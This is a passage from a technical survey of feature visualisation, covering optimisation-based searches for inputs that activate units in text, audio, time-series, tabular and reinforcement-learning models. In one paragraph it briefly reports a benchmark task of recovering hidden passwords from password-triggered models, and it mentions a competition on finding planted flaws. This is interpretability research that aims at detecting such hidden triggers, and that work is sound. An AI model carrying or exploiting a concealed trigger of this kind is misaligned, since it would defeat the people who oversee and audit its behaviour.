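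The comparison counts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and takes the highest activation at any token. The published win rates appear to cover the 102 latents from Gemma Scope. EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92 per cent of latents, the dataset examples on 95 per cent, and GPT-4o on 97 per cent, although GPT-4o had access to the dataset examples and a description of each latent. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60 per cent of latents and lost on 37 per cent. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57 per cent and lost on 38 per cent, but the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 47 to 66 per cent, so its advantage may be due to chance.

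The average activations are harder to trust. *ContextBench* divides each one by the highest activation among the dataset examples, so no dataset example should score more than 1, yet one scores 35. The win rates are more reliable because they compare two methods on the same latent.

Stronger activations can change how a latent is interpreted. One latent's dataset examples suggested that it responds to present-day celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent's automatically written description misled GPT-4o, but the EPO results showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

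*ContextBench* also shows how this kind of search fails. It includes models that behave differently when a password appears in their input, and the task is to recover the password from that behaviour. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases and never recovered one of two or three tokens. As with the unit that responds only to "New York", a partly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one, so the search does not favour keeping the correct tokens it has found, and better estimates of single swaps would not help.

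### ADAPT: combining beam search with swaps

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address the weaknesses they had seen in GCG and BEAST. It begins with beam searches from thousands of single tokens. These searches add tokens at the end of the text and also insert them in the middle, which can improve the context of a token that already activates the unit.

ADAPT then puts the best results through 25 rounds of swaps. In each round, it chooses at random whether to use GCG's swaps or to draw replacement tokens from the model's own predictions, which can include useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

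ADAPT divides its texts into three groups because a single population soon fills with small variations of one text. Each group has two guaranteed places for its best texts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its share. A run therefore yields several independent examples of what activates the unit.

There is a fluency penalty, but it starts low and rises over the course of the run:

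λ at round t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s × (t − t_mid))).

The penalty reaches half its full weight, λ_max, at round t_mid, and s sets how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3. Because the penalty starts low, ADAPT can search for a strong activation first and refine the wording later.

They compared four methods on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

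| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT matched or beat the other methods in every layer. Cardoso and colleagues' raters also found its texts significantly more interpretable than GCG's. These ratings are better evidence than the win rates, since a high activation is only a means to an explanation. It is less clear which parts of ADAPT account for its results, because the researchers tested several of its assumptions but did not compare the full method with versions that lacked one part. All the latents also come from a single model.

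The same search can look for a text that activates two latents together. Simply adding the activations a and b would let it ignore one latent, so Cardoso and colleagues followed earlier work on SAE latents and maximised

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10.

This gives 10 for activations of 10 and 0, about 3,260 for 9 and 1, and 5,120 for 5 and 5, although each pair has the same sum. For a pair with one latent for Marvel films and another for magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). The search can't succeed for some pairs, because two latents that each respond to a different single token will never both be strong at the same position.

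### Why the two comparisons disagree about EPO

EPO beats GCG on 92 per cent of latents in *ContextBench* and on 37 per cent in Cardoso and colleagues' study. Both studies used SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B but set up the comparison differently.

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | One text at a time | Six independent texts, with the best one counting |
| EPO | One population of eight texts | One population of six texts |
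| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| Activation that counts | Highest at any token | At the last token |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The fluency limits hurt GCG because it has no way of staying within them. It produced acceptable texts for 80 latents, compared with 101 for EPO. But the limits can't fully explain EPO's advantage, because its average activation in *ContextBench* was also higher when texts outside the limits were included.

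The division of computing effort probably explains much of the rest. *ContextBench* treats GCG as EPO with a population of one, so EPO works on eight texts and GCG on one. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six texts. GCG used them for six separate searches, while EPO's six soon became variations of the same text at different levels of fluency. With so many local maxima, six separate searches are more likely to succeed. EPO also had at most 9,600 candidates per run, an eighth of the number Thompson and colleagues used.

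The result also depends on the target. When *ContextBench* repeated its comparison using the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest activation at any token, GCG beat EPO on 68 per cent of latents, even within the fluency limits. Neither study therefore shows that one method is better in general. Several independent GCG runs are a strong baseline for reaching the highest possible activation, while EPO makes more sense for seeing how activation and fluency trade off.

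### Whether fluency makes a text more informative

Thompson and colleagues penalised improbable text because they thought the search would otherwise produce gibberish. *ContextBench* adds that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use a model and may reveal more general patterns. On this view, penalising improbable text serves the same purpose as favouring natural spectra in images.

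Cardoso and colleagues doubt that text needs a penalty. Their raters compared texts from GCG with no penalty and with a weight of 1, and the penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 9 lowered the activation across a set of 50 difficult latents, which also counts against the idea that a penalty helps the search avoid poor local maxima.

The ratings are the most direct evidence so far, but they cover only that one weight. The difficult latents came from the last layers Cardoso and colleagues sampled, where activations tend to be much higher than in early layers. A weight of 1 has little influence on the search for a latent that peaks at 200, so one would expect similar ratings. Fluency may also matter more to someone who has only the constructed text than to the raters, who could consult explanations. ADAPT, whose texts the raters liked best, does use a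 penalty, though mainly in the later rounds.

It is also unclear what counts as fluent. Thompson and colleagues set the limit at a cross-entropy of about 6, whereas *ContextBench* accepts values up to 9, which would be nearly five standard deviations above Thompson and colleagues' average for short passages. The two limits come from different language models and texts of different lengths, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a text can pass one test and clearly fail the other. Cross-entropy itself is a reasonable proxy for fluency. When five people rated 80 texts for *ContextBench*, their average ratings followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But very low values are suspect, because a text that repeats one word is easy to predict.

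Researchers still set the weight by judgement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compares several text searches on a different objective, and chose roughly the smallest weight that made the texts look more fluent.

How fluent the text should be depends on the question. An unconstrained search may produce text the model will never be given in practice, which would not show how a unit behaves on ordinary text. But the misspellings and odd combinations that activated the "example" neuron were informative because they were unusual, and a strict limit on cross-entropy would have excluded some of them.

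### Trying every token

If a unit responds to particular words, a search can skip the estimate and test the whole vocabulary. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own tests) that places every token in a few short templates and records the latent's activation.

In one case, the agent started with 45 dataset examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. Most of them pointed to the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated the latent, none of which appeared in the examples. They included three Italian words, "Nel", "Nella" and "Nei", with activations between 15 and 22, and two run-together English ones, "inthe" at 29 and "InThe" at about 40. The agent's most specific explanation was that the latent responds to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", which combine "in" and "the". But the two highest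 activations were for English tokens, so the latent may respond to the meaning "in the" in both languages. The missing tokens may well occur in the full corpus, but someone relying on the 45 examples would have missed them.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a scan takes 50,000 short tests per template, fewer than the 76,800 in a full run of EPO, and is certain to find the best single token for that template. It also avoids the needle-in-a-haystack problem, because it doesn't rely on a gradient to find the right token. But trying every pair of tokens would take 2.5 billion tests, so units that depend on several words still require a search that tests only a small share of the possibilities.

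## Sound and time series

Sound and sensor recordings avoid the main difficulty of text, because a search can change their values slightly and follow the gradient as it would on an image. It is harder to make the result resemble a real recording and then work out what it contains.

### Waveforms, spectrograms and phase

A search for a sound can adjust either its waveform or its spectrogram. A waveform lists the air pressure at successive moments. A spectrogram is a grid of time against frequency, and each cell records how strong one range of frequencies is at one time. To compute it, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, applies a Fourier transform to each, keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases, which determine where the peaks of each wave fall within the window.

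The Fourier transform of a window with only two samples, a and b, consists of a + b and a − b. The spectrogram keeps only their magnitudes, |a + b| and |a − b|. If both magnitudes are 1, the window could be (1, 0), (0, 1), or either of these with the sign reversed, so the spectrogram shows that there was a click but not which sample it was in.

Because the windows overlap, a search can also produce a spectrogram that no sound has. For example, a sound of three samples might have one window covering the first two samples and another covering the last two. If the search gives the first window magnitudes of 2 and 0 and the second window magnitudes of 0 and 0, the middle sample must be 1 or −1 to fit the first window and 0 to fit the second. Real windows overlap heavily too. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues studied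 a singing detector whose windows contain 1,024 samples and start 315 samples apart, so neighbouring windows share about 69 per cent of their samples.

To play a constructed spectrogram, software has to choose phases and find a waveform whose spectrogram is close to it. The two spectrograms will usually still differ, and the activation may drop, much as it does when a search over embeddings rounds its result to real tokens. Running the finished sound through the network and reporting that activation is therefore worthwhile.

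Optimising the waveform avoids this problem. The conversion to a spectrogram becomes the network's first step, and backpropagation passes through it to the samples. The search has more numbers to adjust, about 35,000 for the detector's 1.6-second excerpts compared with 9,200 in the spectrogram. However, every result is a playable sound.

A playable sound can still be noise. If a unit measures only the energy between 500 and 1,000 hertz, a hummed note and a hiss in that range can activate it equally. The objective does not favour the hum, so a search that starts from noise will probably end with a hiss.

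### Activation maximisation on a speech recogniser

Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, applied the method to a network that predicts letters from spectrograms. Each prediction can draw on 206 time steps and 128 frequency bands. They chose neurons that responded strongly when the network predicted the letter "a", and optimised an input for each over 250 steps, with small penalties on the size of the input's values.

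The neuron in the first layer responded to energy moving towards higher frequencies. The one in the second layer responded to several changes in intensity, mainly at low frequencies. The inputs for the eighth layer and the output did not look like spectrograms, and Krug and Stober could not interpret them. They concluded that the network had not learned a single abstract representation of each letter. They found this unsurprising because a letter can have different pronunciations, like the "a" in "cat" and "cake".

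The weak prior is another possible explanation. Penalties on size don't discourage fine speckle in images, and there is no reason to expect them to in spectrograms. Krug and Stober considered a stronger prior but worried that it would make the results resemble the data without revealing more about the network.

*Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* (2017) gives a more favourable account. Its network detects everyday sounds that may overlap. For each neuron, the search started from random noise and ran for 100 steps. The patterns became more complex in deeper layers. The paper presents this as confirmation that the filters had specialised, though people may still be unable to name a complex pattern.

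Krug and Stober got clearer results by averaging real inputs. They collected the spectrograms for which the network predicted a given letter, used the gradient to find the moment that most affected each prediction, and shifted each spectrogram to put that moment at the centre. They then averaged the spectrograms and subtracted the average for all letters. The result for "a" had two bands of energy, at about 700 and 2,700 hertz, as expected of a vowel. The result for "t" had a short burst across all frequencies, typical of the consonant. Neither pattern was visible when they averaged the spectrograms without aligning them.

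These averages show what the inputs have in common, but the network may use only part of it. Krug and Stober point out that a letter's average may contain two bands even when the network relies on only one.

### Singing with a generative prior

Mishra and colleagues used a stronger prior for their singing detector. They trained a generative model on pop music to turn a list of 128 random numbers, z, into a spectrogram, and then searched over z instead of the spectrogram's cells:

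z* = argmax [ f(g(z)) + λ log p(z) ].

Here g(z) is the generated spectrogram, and p(z) is the probability density of z under the distribution it was sampled from during training. The second term favours values of z that were common in training.

The detector outputs a probability, which came close to 0 or 1 after a few steps. Its slope there is close to zero, so the search stalled. Mishra and colleagues therefore maximised the score from which the network calculates the probability.

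They tried 27 combinations of step size, number of steps and λ. For each, they constructed 50 examples and compared their activations with those of the 50 real excerpts that activated the unit most:

D = (difference between the average activations)² + v₁ + v₂ − 2√(v₁v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two sets. D is 0 if the averages and variances match, so this measure penalises examples that activate the unit much more than any real music does.

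| Setting | Step size | λ | Steps | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.65 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.9 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,558 |

The best and worst settings have the same λ. With more and larger steps, the search drove the activation as high as 78 and produced energies about ten times those in real spectrograms. Searching with a generative model can therefore still produce an implausible result if the search moves too far from its starting point.

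With the best setting, Mishra and colleagues started from four random values of z and searched from each to maximise and then to minimise the detector's output. The detector gave the starting examples probabilities of singing between 3 and 82 per cent. Maximisation raised these to at least 95 per cent, and minimisation lowered them to about 0.2 per cent or less. The maximised examples had more energy at regularly spaced frequencies, as voices do, and little below the range of the human voice. The minimised examples had more bass and stronger drum hits.

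Comparing two results from the same starting input helps to interpret them, because the differences come from the search and not from the random choice of music. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* makes a similar comparison by subtracting the constructed input from the starting one. However, the evidence that the singing detector's examples are readable comes from their spectrograms and some initial listening by the researchers, who already knew what the unit was supposed to detect.

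### Model metamers

Controlled listening tests have been much less encouraging. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, called the matched inputs described earlier "model metamers", after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

In the larger study of 2023, Feather and colleagues started each sound as a waveform of very quiet noise and minimised

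‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A lists the activations for the real sound and A′ those for the constructed one. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3), the mismatch is 1/5. The search ran for 24,000 steps, and the largest permitted step halved every 3,000. Many activations were zero at the start, which left the search without a slope to follow, so Feather and colleagues replaced the zero slope at the matched stage with a slope of 1.

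They made metamers of 400 speech clips. Each listener heard only one version of a clip, either the original or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could recognise a word because they had already heard the original. In the laboratory, people identified 86 per cent of the words in natural clips, and online listeners did about as well. With 793 possible words, a guess would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Metamers from early stages sounded close to the originals, while those from late stages sounded like noise. For images, recognition of metamers from the last stages was near chance, at about 6 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for natural images in the laboratory.

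Matching a single unit constrains the sound far less than matching a whole stage of the network. If matching a whole stage can leave a word unrecognisable, a noisy result for a single unit is weak evidence that the unit detects noise or that the search failed. The unit may respond both to speech and to many sounds that no person would hear as speech.

Some of the noise comes from the network itself, since adversarial training usually made the words more recognisable. The improvement was larger when Feather and colleagues altered the cochleagram, a spectrogram modelled on the ear, than when they altered the waveform. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

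A prior can also help, though less. Penalties on roughness and extreme values made metamers from one image network easier to recognise, but still far less recognisable than photographs. Feather and colleagues note that it isn't obvious which penalty to use for audio.

The search method can also affect how recognisable the results are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search that moves further from the original image while leaving a network's response nearly unchanged. Other networks classified its late-layer images far more accurately than metamers from the same kind of network. A metamer is therefore only one of many inputs that produce nearly the same response, and others may be easier to recognise. The comparison tested networks on images, so it doesn't show whether people would find sounds made this way easier to understand.

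Networks can still provide a quick first check. In experiments by Feather and colleagues, how well people recognised one network's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did, for both images and sounds. If several other speech recognisers can't identify a constructed word, people probably can't either. But only a listening test can confirm that people can recognise a sound, and the listeners should not know the answer in advance.

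### Why curves are hard to read

People can at least listen to a sound. A curve of engine vibration means little to most viewers, and even an engineer may not know which of its bumps affected the network. Researchers usually add three kinds of prior: penalties or filters that smooth the curve, limits on its frequencies, and limits on its amplitude. Each can remove unrealistic features, but viewers may still not know what the remaining ones mean.

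Feature visualisation is also harder when a unit responds to a pattern at any position. Suppose a unit's activation is its strongest response to a three-point-wide bump anywhere in a 500-point recording. The bump can occupy 498 positions, all equally good, so the search may find a different one from each random start. Averaging all 498 curves would reduce a bump of height 1 to about 0.006, which is why Krug and Stober had to align their spectrograms first.

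If the unit instead adds up the responses at all positions, the search can fit up to 166 separate bumps. The curve will then look periodic, although a real recording may contain only one. Moving or removing a single bump and measuring the activation again can distinguish these cases.

### Sequence Dreaming on engine recordings

Schlegel and colleagues developed Sequence Dreaming for the engine recordings described earlier. They trained the network on 3,601 recordings and tested it on 1,320. Their method aims for a chosen activation, S*, instead of the highest possible one, and minimises

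((S(x) − S*) / S*)² + λ₁ × Σ|x_t|^α + λ₂ × TV(x) + λ₃ × SM(x).

S(x) is the class score. The second term discourages extreme values, especially when α is large. TV is total variation, which raises the differences between neighbouring points to a power β between 1 and 2. SM averages the absolute values of those differences.

With β = 2, the curve (0, 0, 2) has a TV of 4 and the curve (0, 1, 2) has a TV of 2, while SM is 1 for both. TV therefore penalises a sudden jump more than a gradual rise, whereas SM penalises the total amount of movement. Both penalise the zigzag (0, 2, 0) more heavily, with a TV of 8 and an SM of 2.

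The search starts from a real recording, often the one whose activations are closest to the average. It blurs the curve, keeps its values within set limits and adds noise when progress stops. Schlegel and colleagues chose the settings by trying many combinations, with between 5 and 100 steps, and found that the best ones depended heavily on the dataset.

They compared their results with those of a method that Ellis and colleagues published in 2021 for recordings of electrical activity in the body. That method changes the frequencies of a signal instead of its individual points. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance between each result's activations and the average activations for real recordings.

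| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.11 to 5.18 | 0.10 to 4.61 |
| Ellis and colleagues' method | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Sequence Dreaming, typical activation | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Sequence Dreaming, high activation | 8.41 | 3.53 |

Sequence Dreaming could therefore aim for either typical or unusual activations, although one of its high-activation results lay outside the range of real recordings. The frequency method produced attractive but rather periodic curves. Schlegel and colleagues measured distance using the recordings themselves instead of the activations. The frequency method's result for the second class had a distance of 54, not far beyond the maximum of 34 for real recordings, but its result for the first class had a distance of about 23,800, so working with frequencies did not reliably produce a realistic signal.

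The two methods produced very different curves, but their activations were similarly typical. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network learned patterns other than rhythms, and that the frequency method misses these patterns. Another possible explanation is that the network accepts many dissimilar inputs, as the speech networks did. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because no engineer interpreted the curves and nobody tested whether they helped people predict the network's decisions.

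### SAE latents in audio models

Recent work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offers more precise units to study, called latents. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Some latents responded to sounds such as laughter, whispering and environmental noise. More than half of the latents stayed consistent across training runs with different random starting values. A sound constructed to activate one of the others might reflect the particular SAE as much as the speech model, so it makes sense to check a latent's stability before visualising it.

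Aparin and colleagues also tested latents by changing them inside the model, which reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70 per cent with almost no increase in transcription errors. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) likewise uses latents to detect and correct text that Whisper invents. Such interventions give evidence about what a latent does without anyone having to recognise a constructed sound.

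For models that generate audio, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on the compressed representations of audio autoencoders, networks that encode a sound and then reconstruct it. It then relates the SAE latents to pitch, amplitude and timbre. Because the audio autoencoder has a decoder, one could strengthen a latent and hear the change, although the sound would also depend on what the decoder can produce.

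## Tables and the state variables of agents

Like a sound, a row of a table is a list of numbers, but its columns have different units and follow different rules. Researchers have published very little on feature visualisation for tables. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, claims that nothing technical prevents it, but adds that "You might not call it feature visualization any longer". The result would be a row of data rather than something to look at.

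The few published examples mostly use the method to rank columns. Bautiste et al. (2023), in *Explaintable*, use activation maximisation to find columns that a network can do without, and give preliminary results for one large network. *Exploring Neural Networks and Related Visualization Techniques in Gene Expression Data* constructs a set of values for 414 genes that maximises the activation of the neuron for a class, to identify the genes with the most influence. Gene expression data is an easy kind of table because every column is the same kind of measurement.

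*Unsupervised and supervised learning with neural network for human transcriptome analysis* studies a network that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue. The paper sets the network's inputs at random to their highest or lowest values, a million times, and averages the patterns that strongly activate each neuron. Averaging can hide combinations of inputs. If a neuron responds when exactly one of two genes is highly expressed, its two best patterns average to an intermediate value for both.

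### An invented credit model

Mixed columns cause more trouble. Suppose a credit model, invented for this example, computes

score = 2 × income + owner + renter.

Income is measured in standard deviations above the average. The other two columns are 0-or-1 flags for owning and renting a home, and exactly one of them is 1 for every applicant. If income has no limit and each flag can take any value between 0 and 1, gradient ascent raises income indefinitely and sets both flags to 1. With income capped at 3, the result scores 8 but describes someone who both owns and rents, while the best valid row scores 7.

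The impossible row is also misleading. In valid rows the two flags always add up to 1, so housing has no effect on the score, yet the constructed row suggests that owning and renting both raise it. Training on real applicants can't settle the matter. A second model could compute

score = 2 × income + 101 × owner + 101 × renter − 100.

It gives every real applicant the same score as the first model, but it gives the impossible applicant 108.

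A softmax over the owner and renter flags would make them add up to 1. With only two categories, it is simpler to run one search for owners and another for renters, adjusting only the numerical columns. Three columns with five categories each would need 125 searches, one for each combination.

### Rules that link columns

Limiting each column separately is not enough. Suppose the model also adds a point for each year employed and subtracts half a point for each year of age. Ages run from 18 to 70 and years employed from 0 to 50. Nobody starts work before 16, so years employed can't exceed age minus 16.

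| How the search handles the rule | Age | Years employed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 18 | 50 | 41 |
| Cuts years employed at the end | 18 | 2 | −7 |
| Moves to the nearest valid row at the end | 42 | 26 | 5 |
| Moves to the nearest valid row after every step | 66 | 50 | 17 |

The first row is within the limits of both columns but describes an 18-year-old with 50 years of work. Correcting the row only at the end makes it valid, but poor. If the search corrects the row after every step, it moves along the boundary of what the rule allows until it reaches the best valid row, which describes a person near retirement. The rule therefore makes the unit appear to mean "old" instead of "young".

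### Edges and units of measurement

Constructed rows tend to have values at the edges of the allowed range. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum there, because moving in the right direction keeps raising it. Many networks use functions of the form max(0, a), so they behave like a weighted sum within each small region of inputs. They can peak in the middle of the range only where these regions meet.

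An extreme value may therefore reflect only the limit the researcher chose. In the credit model, income ends at 3 because the cap is 3. Replacing the cap with a penalty of λ × income² doesn't help, because the search then ends at an income of 1/λ. It is worth repeating the search with several limits and trusting only what stays the same, such as the direction a column moves.

The units of a column also affect the search. With a step size of 0.1, the first step in the credit model raises income by 0.2 standard deviations, or £3,000 if a standard deviation is £15,000. If the column is in pounds instead, the slope falls to 2/15,000 per pound and the same step size raises income by about a thousandth of a penny, while the flags move as fast as before. The scores of real applicants haven't changed, but a search that stops after a fixed number of steps would suggest that the model's score depends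 only on housing. In a network with several local maxima, changing the units can also change which one the search reaches. Dividing each column by its standard deviation is a sensible default, though other scalings are possible.

### Decision trees and exact search

Some models for tables have no useful gradient. *TuneTables* (2024) lists gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, among the competitive methods for classifying tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each row, such as whether income exceeds £30,000, and gives the same output to all rows with the same results. The slope is therefore zero at £29,000, where another pound changes nothing, and undefined at the threshold, where the output jumps.

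A single tree is nevertheless easy to search. One lists the output at each leaf, skips any leaf whose conditions no valid row can meet, picks the highest output left and reads off the conditions that lead to it. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 100 outputs to compare.

An exhaustive search works with any model when a table has few columns. Ten yes-or-no columns, three columns with five categories each and two numerical columns rounded to 100 levels each allow 1.28 billion possible rows. A computer that tests a million rows per second would finish in about 21 minutes. Tables with many more columns have too many possible rows for an exhaustive search, just as there are too many possible images and texts.

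Mixed-integer programming can find the best row without testing every one. It maximises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The rules of the credit table fit directly:

owner + renter = 1, with both either 0 or 1

years employed ≤ age − 16.

A network's calculation fits too. To express z = max(0, a), one adds a variable d that is 0 or 1 and a constant M larger than any value a can take, positive or negative:

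z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ M × d, z ≤ a + M × (1 − d).

These conditions force z to equal a when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0. A solver that finishes returns the best valid row and a proof that no valid row does better. Gradient ascent never provides such a proof. But in the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of such functions, so the approach suits small networks. Small tables, unlike text, can be searched in full even though both are discrete, so discreteness alone is not the obstacle.

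### Methods that already handle valid rows

Two related fields have had to write down the rules of a table for their own purposes. Counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to a real row that changes a model's decision:

minimise distance(x, x₀) subject to f(x) ≥ t, with x valid.

Here x₀ is the real row and t is the required score. The user can fix some columns, such as place of birth, and let others move in only one direction, as age does. In the credit model, a renter with average income scores 1. If a loan requires a score of 4, the search raises income by 1.5 standard deviations. The result stays away from the edge of the range because the search stops once it reaches t.

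Constrained robustness testing searches for valid table rows that make a model fail. To be valid, a row may have to satisfy arithmetic rules, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts, so changing one part means changing the total as well.

Adapting either kind of tool means replacing the model's decision with a unit's activation and keeping the rules. A counterfactual describes only the inputs near one real row, so it makes sense to start from many different rows and see which changes recur.

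Other work on tables explains models without constructing inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a tabular network and describes each latent with rules that fit the training rows activating it. *Alike Parts* (2026) explains random forests, which combine many decision trees, by selecting representative rows from the data, so the rows are valid.

### Prototype Generation

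Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, present a version of feature visualisation that requires no dataset. They tested it only on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, but said that they would apply it to tabular data and language. It was later used, again on images, in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), where entrants looked for flaws planted in a network. No test on tables seems to have followed.

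A method that needs no data would be valuable for tables, since many hold private records. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes from a model's weights, gives healthcare as an example of a field where outsiders may not see the training data. But Tagade and Rumbelow used data to tune their method. They tried 125 combinations of random rotation, shift and rescaling, and chose the one whose result produced activations most like the average for 100 photographs of goldfish.

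They define a prototype as an image that maximises a class score while keeping the network's internal activations close to those for real inputs. The search adjusts pixels directly, with random transformations and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. They compared the prototypes for 11 classes with 100 photographs of each class. In 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers, the prototype's activations were closer to the class average than those of a typical photograph. On a second measure, rank correlation, the prototypes did better in only 38 layers.

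They also used prototypes to predict errors. The prototype for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. It recognised them on 72.5 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of darker-skinned people, but with about 50 images in each group, chance could explain this gap. The evidence looks stronger for a second prediction, that the network would recognise mortarboards less often in images with a face. It recognised them in 92.3 per cent of images without a face and 70.5 per cent of images with one.

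Most of the method's priors have no equivalent in tables. Columns can't be rotated, and their order is arbitrary, so a penalty on differences between neighbouring columns would depend on how someone arranged the file. Comparing internal activations also works for tables, but it requires real rows.

### Models that take a whole table as input

Tabular foundation models, which are newer, take a different kind of input. *VIP-COP* (2026) explains that such a model receives a labelled table together with new rows, and predicts the new rows' labels without changing its weights. The best-known family, TabPFN, learned to do this from synthetic tables.

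When a model's input includes labelled rows as well as a new one, a unit's activation depends on the whole table. If a unit measures how far a new applicant's income lies above the average in the labelled rows, the search can increase its activation by raising the applicant's income or lowering everyone else's. A researcher must either fix the labelled rows, and get a result that holds for that table, or search over the whole table, which has 1,000 entries to adjust if it has 100 rows and 10 columns.

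Researchers already run such searches to improve predictions. *In-Context Data Distillation with TabPFN* (2024) uses gradients to construct a small table that can replace a large one, and notes that TabPFN can use the constructed rows even if they don't follow the original distribution. *TuneTables* optimises embeddings instead of rows, so people can't read the result as a table.

*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also optimises added rows, but keeps their labels and categorical entries fixed. It includes a control that feature visualisation could copy, which is to add the same rows without optimising them. On a dataset about concrete, adding 32 optimised rows lowered the error by 0.684 per cent, while adding the unoptimised rows raised it by 0.063 per cent. This comparison separates the effect of the search from the effect of having more rows.

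Studies of how these models work rely mainly on other methods. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) trains simple models to read quantities from TabPFN's activations, and recovers the coefficients of linear relationships and intermediate results of arithmetic. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) looks for the components that cause particular computations. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that TabPFN v2 predicts by an attention-weighted vote over the labelled rows. Directions found with such methods could serve as units if they keep their meaning across tables. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) tests this for one quantity that a model must infer from its table.

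### States that an agent never reaches

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action. The state may be an image, such as a video game frame, or a list of variables, such as position and speed. Such a list resembles a row of a table, but the rules linking its entries come from the environment and the agent's own behaviour, and often nobody has written them down.

Suppose a ball falls from a height of 10 metres, without air resistance, and a unit adds its height in metres to its speed in metres per second. Height ranges from 0 to 10 and speed from 0 to 14. A search within these limits ends at a height of 10 and a speed of 14, where the unit gives 24. The ball never has both values at once, because it only reaches a speed of 14 as it hits the ground. Along its actual path, the unit peaks at 14.9, one second into the fall, when the ball is 5.1 metres up and moving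 at 9.8 metres per second.

A state can also be possible in the environment but outside the agent's experience because its actions never lead there. Such states may be the most interesting for finding flaws.

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) first tried direct activation maximisation on agents that play Atari games. The results looked nothing like game frames, even with blurring, total variation penalties and random transformations. They then trained a generative model on 10,000 frames from each agent's play and searched through the model instead. The quantities they maximised included the agent's estimate of the reward from a chosen action, and the gap between its estimates for the best and worst actions.

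In Seaquest, a submarine game, many of the constructed frames showed very little oxygen. These frames appeared whichever action the search maximised, although surfacing was the only sensible choice. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. When they constructed states in which the agent expected a low reward, none showed an imminent collision with a person. They suspected that the agent did not recognise the danger, and in a second simulator, with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. This confirmed the flaw, but the missing collisions are weaker evidence of it than they seem, because a generative model trained only on careful pedestrians may be unable to generate a collision, whatever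 the agent has learned.

Rupprecht and colleagues compared each state with the nearest training frame to show that the states were new. In 73 per cent of samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed substantially. This measures novelty, but a new frame may still show a situation the game can't produce.

A search can also stay among reachable states by using a simulator. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, trains a network to simulate the environment so that gradients can pass back through time. The draft uses these gradients to explain behaviour, but in principle a search could use them to adjust the agent's earlier actions instead of the state itself. The resulting states would then be reachable to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

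### Environments with little variety

Feature visualisation can fail even when every observation is an image, because the agent has seen too narrow a range of images. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character avoids enemies and saws to reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, gradient ascent produced only "featureless clouds of color". The researchers varied the random shifts, penalised extreme colours, changed the objective and retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, but none of these changes helped.

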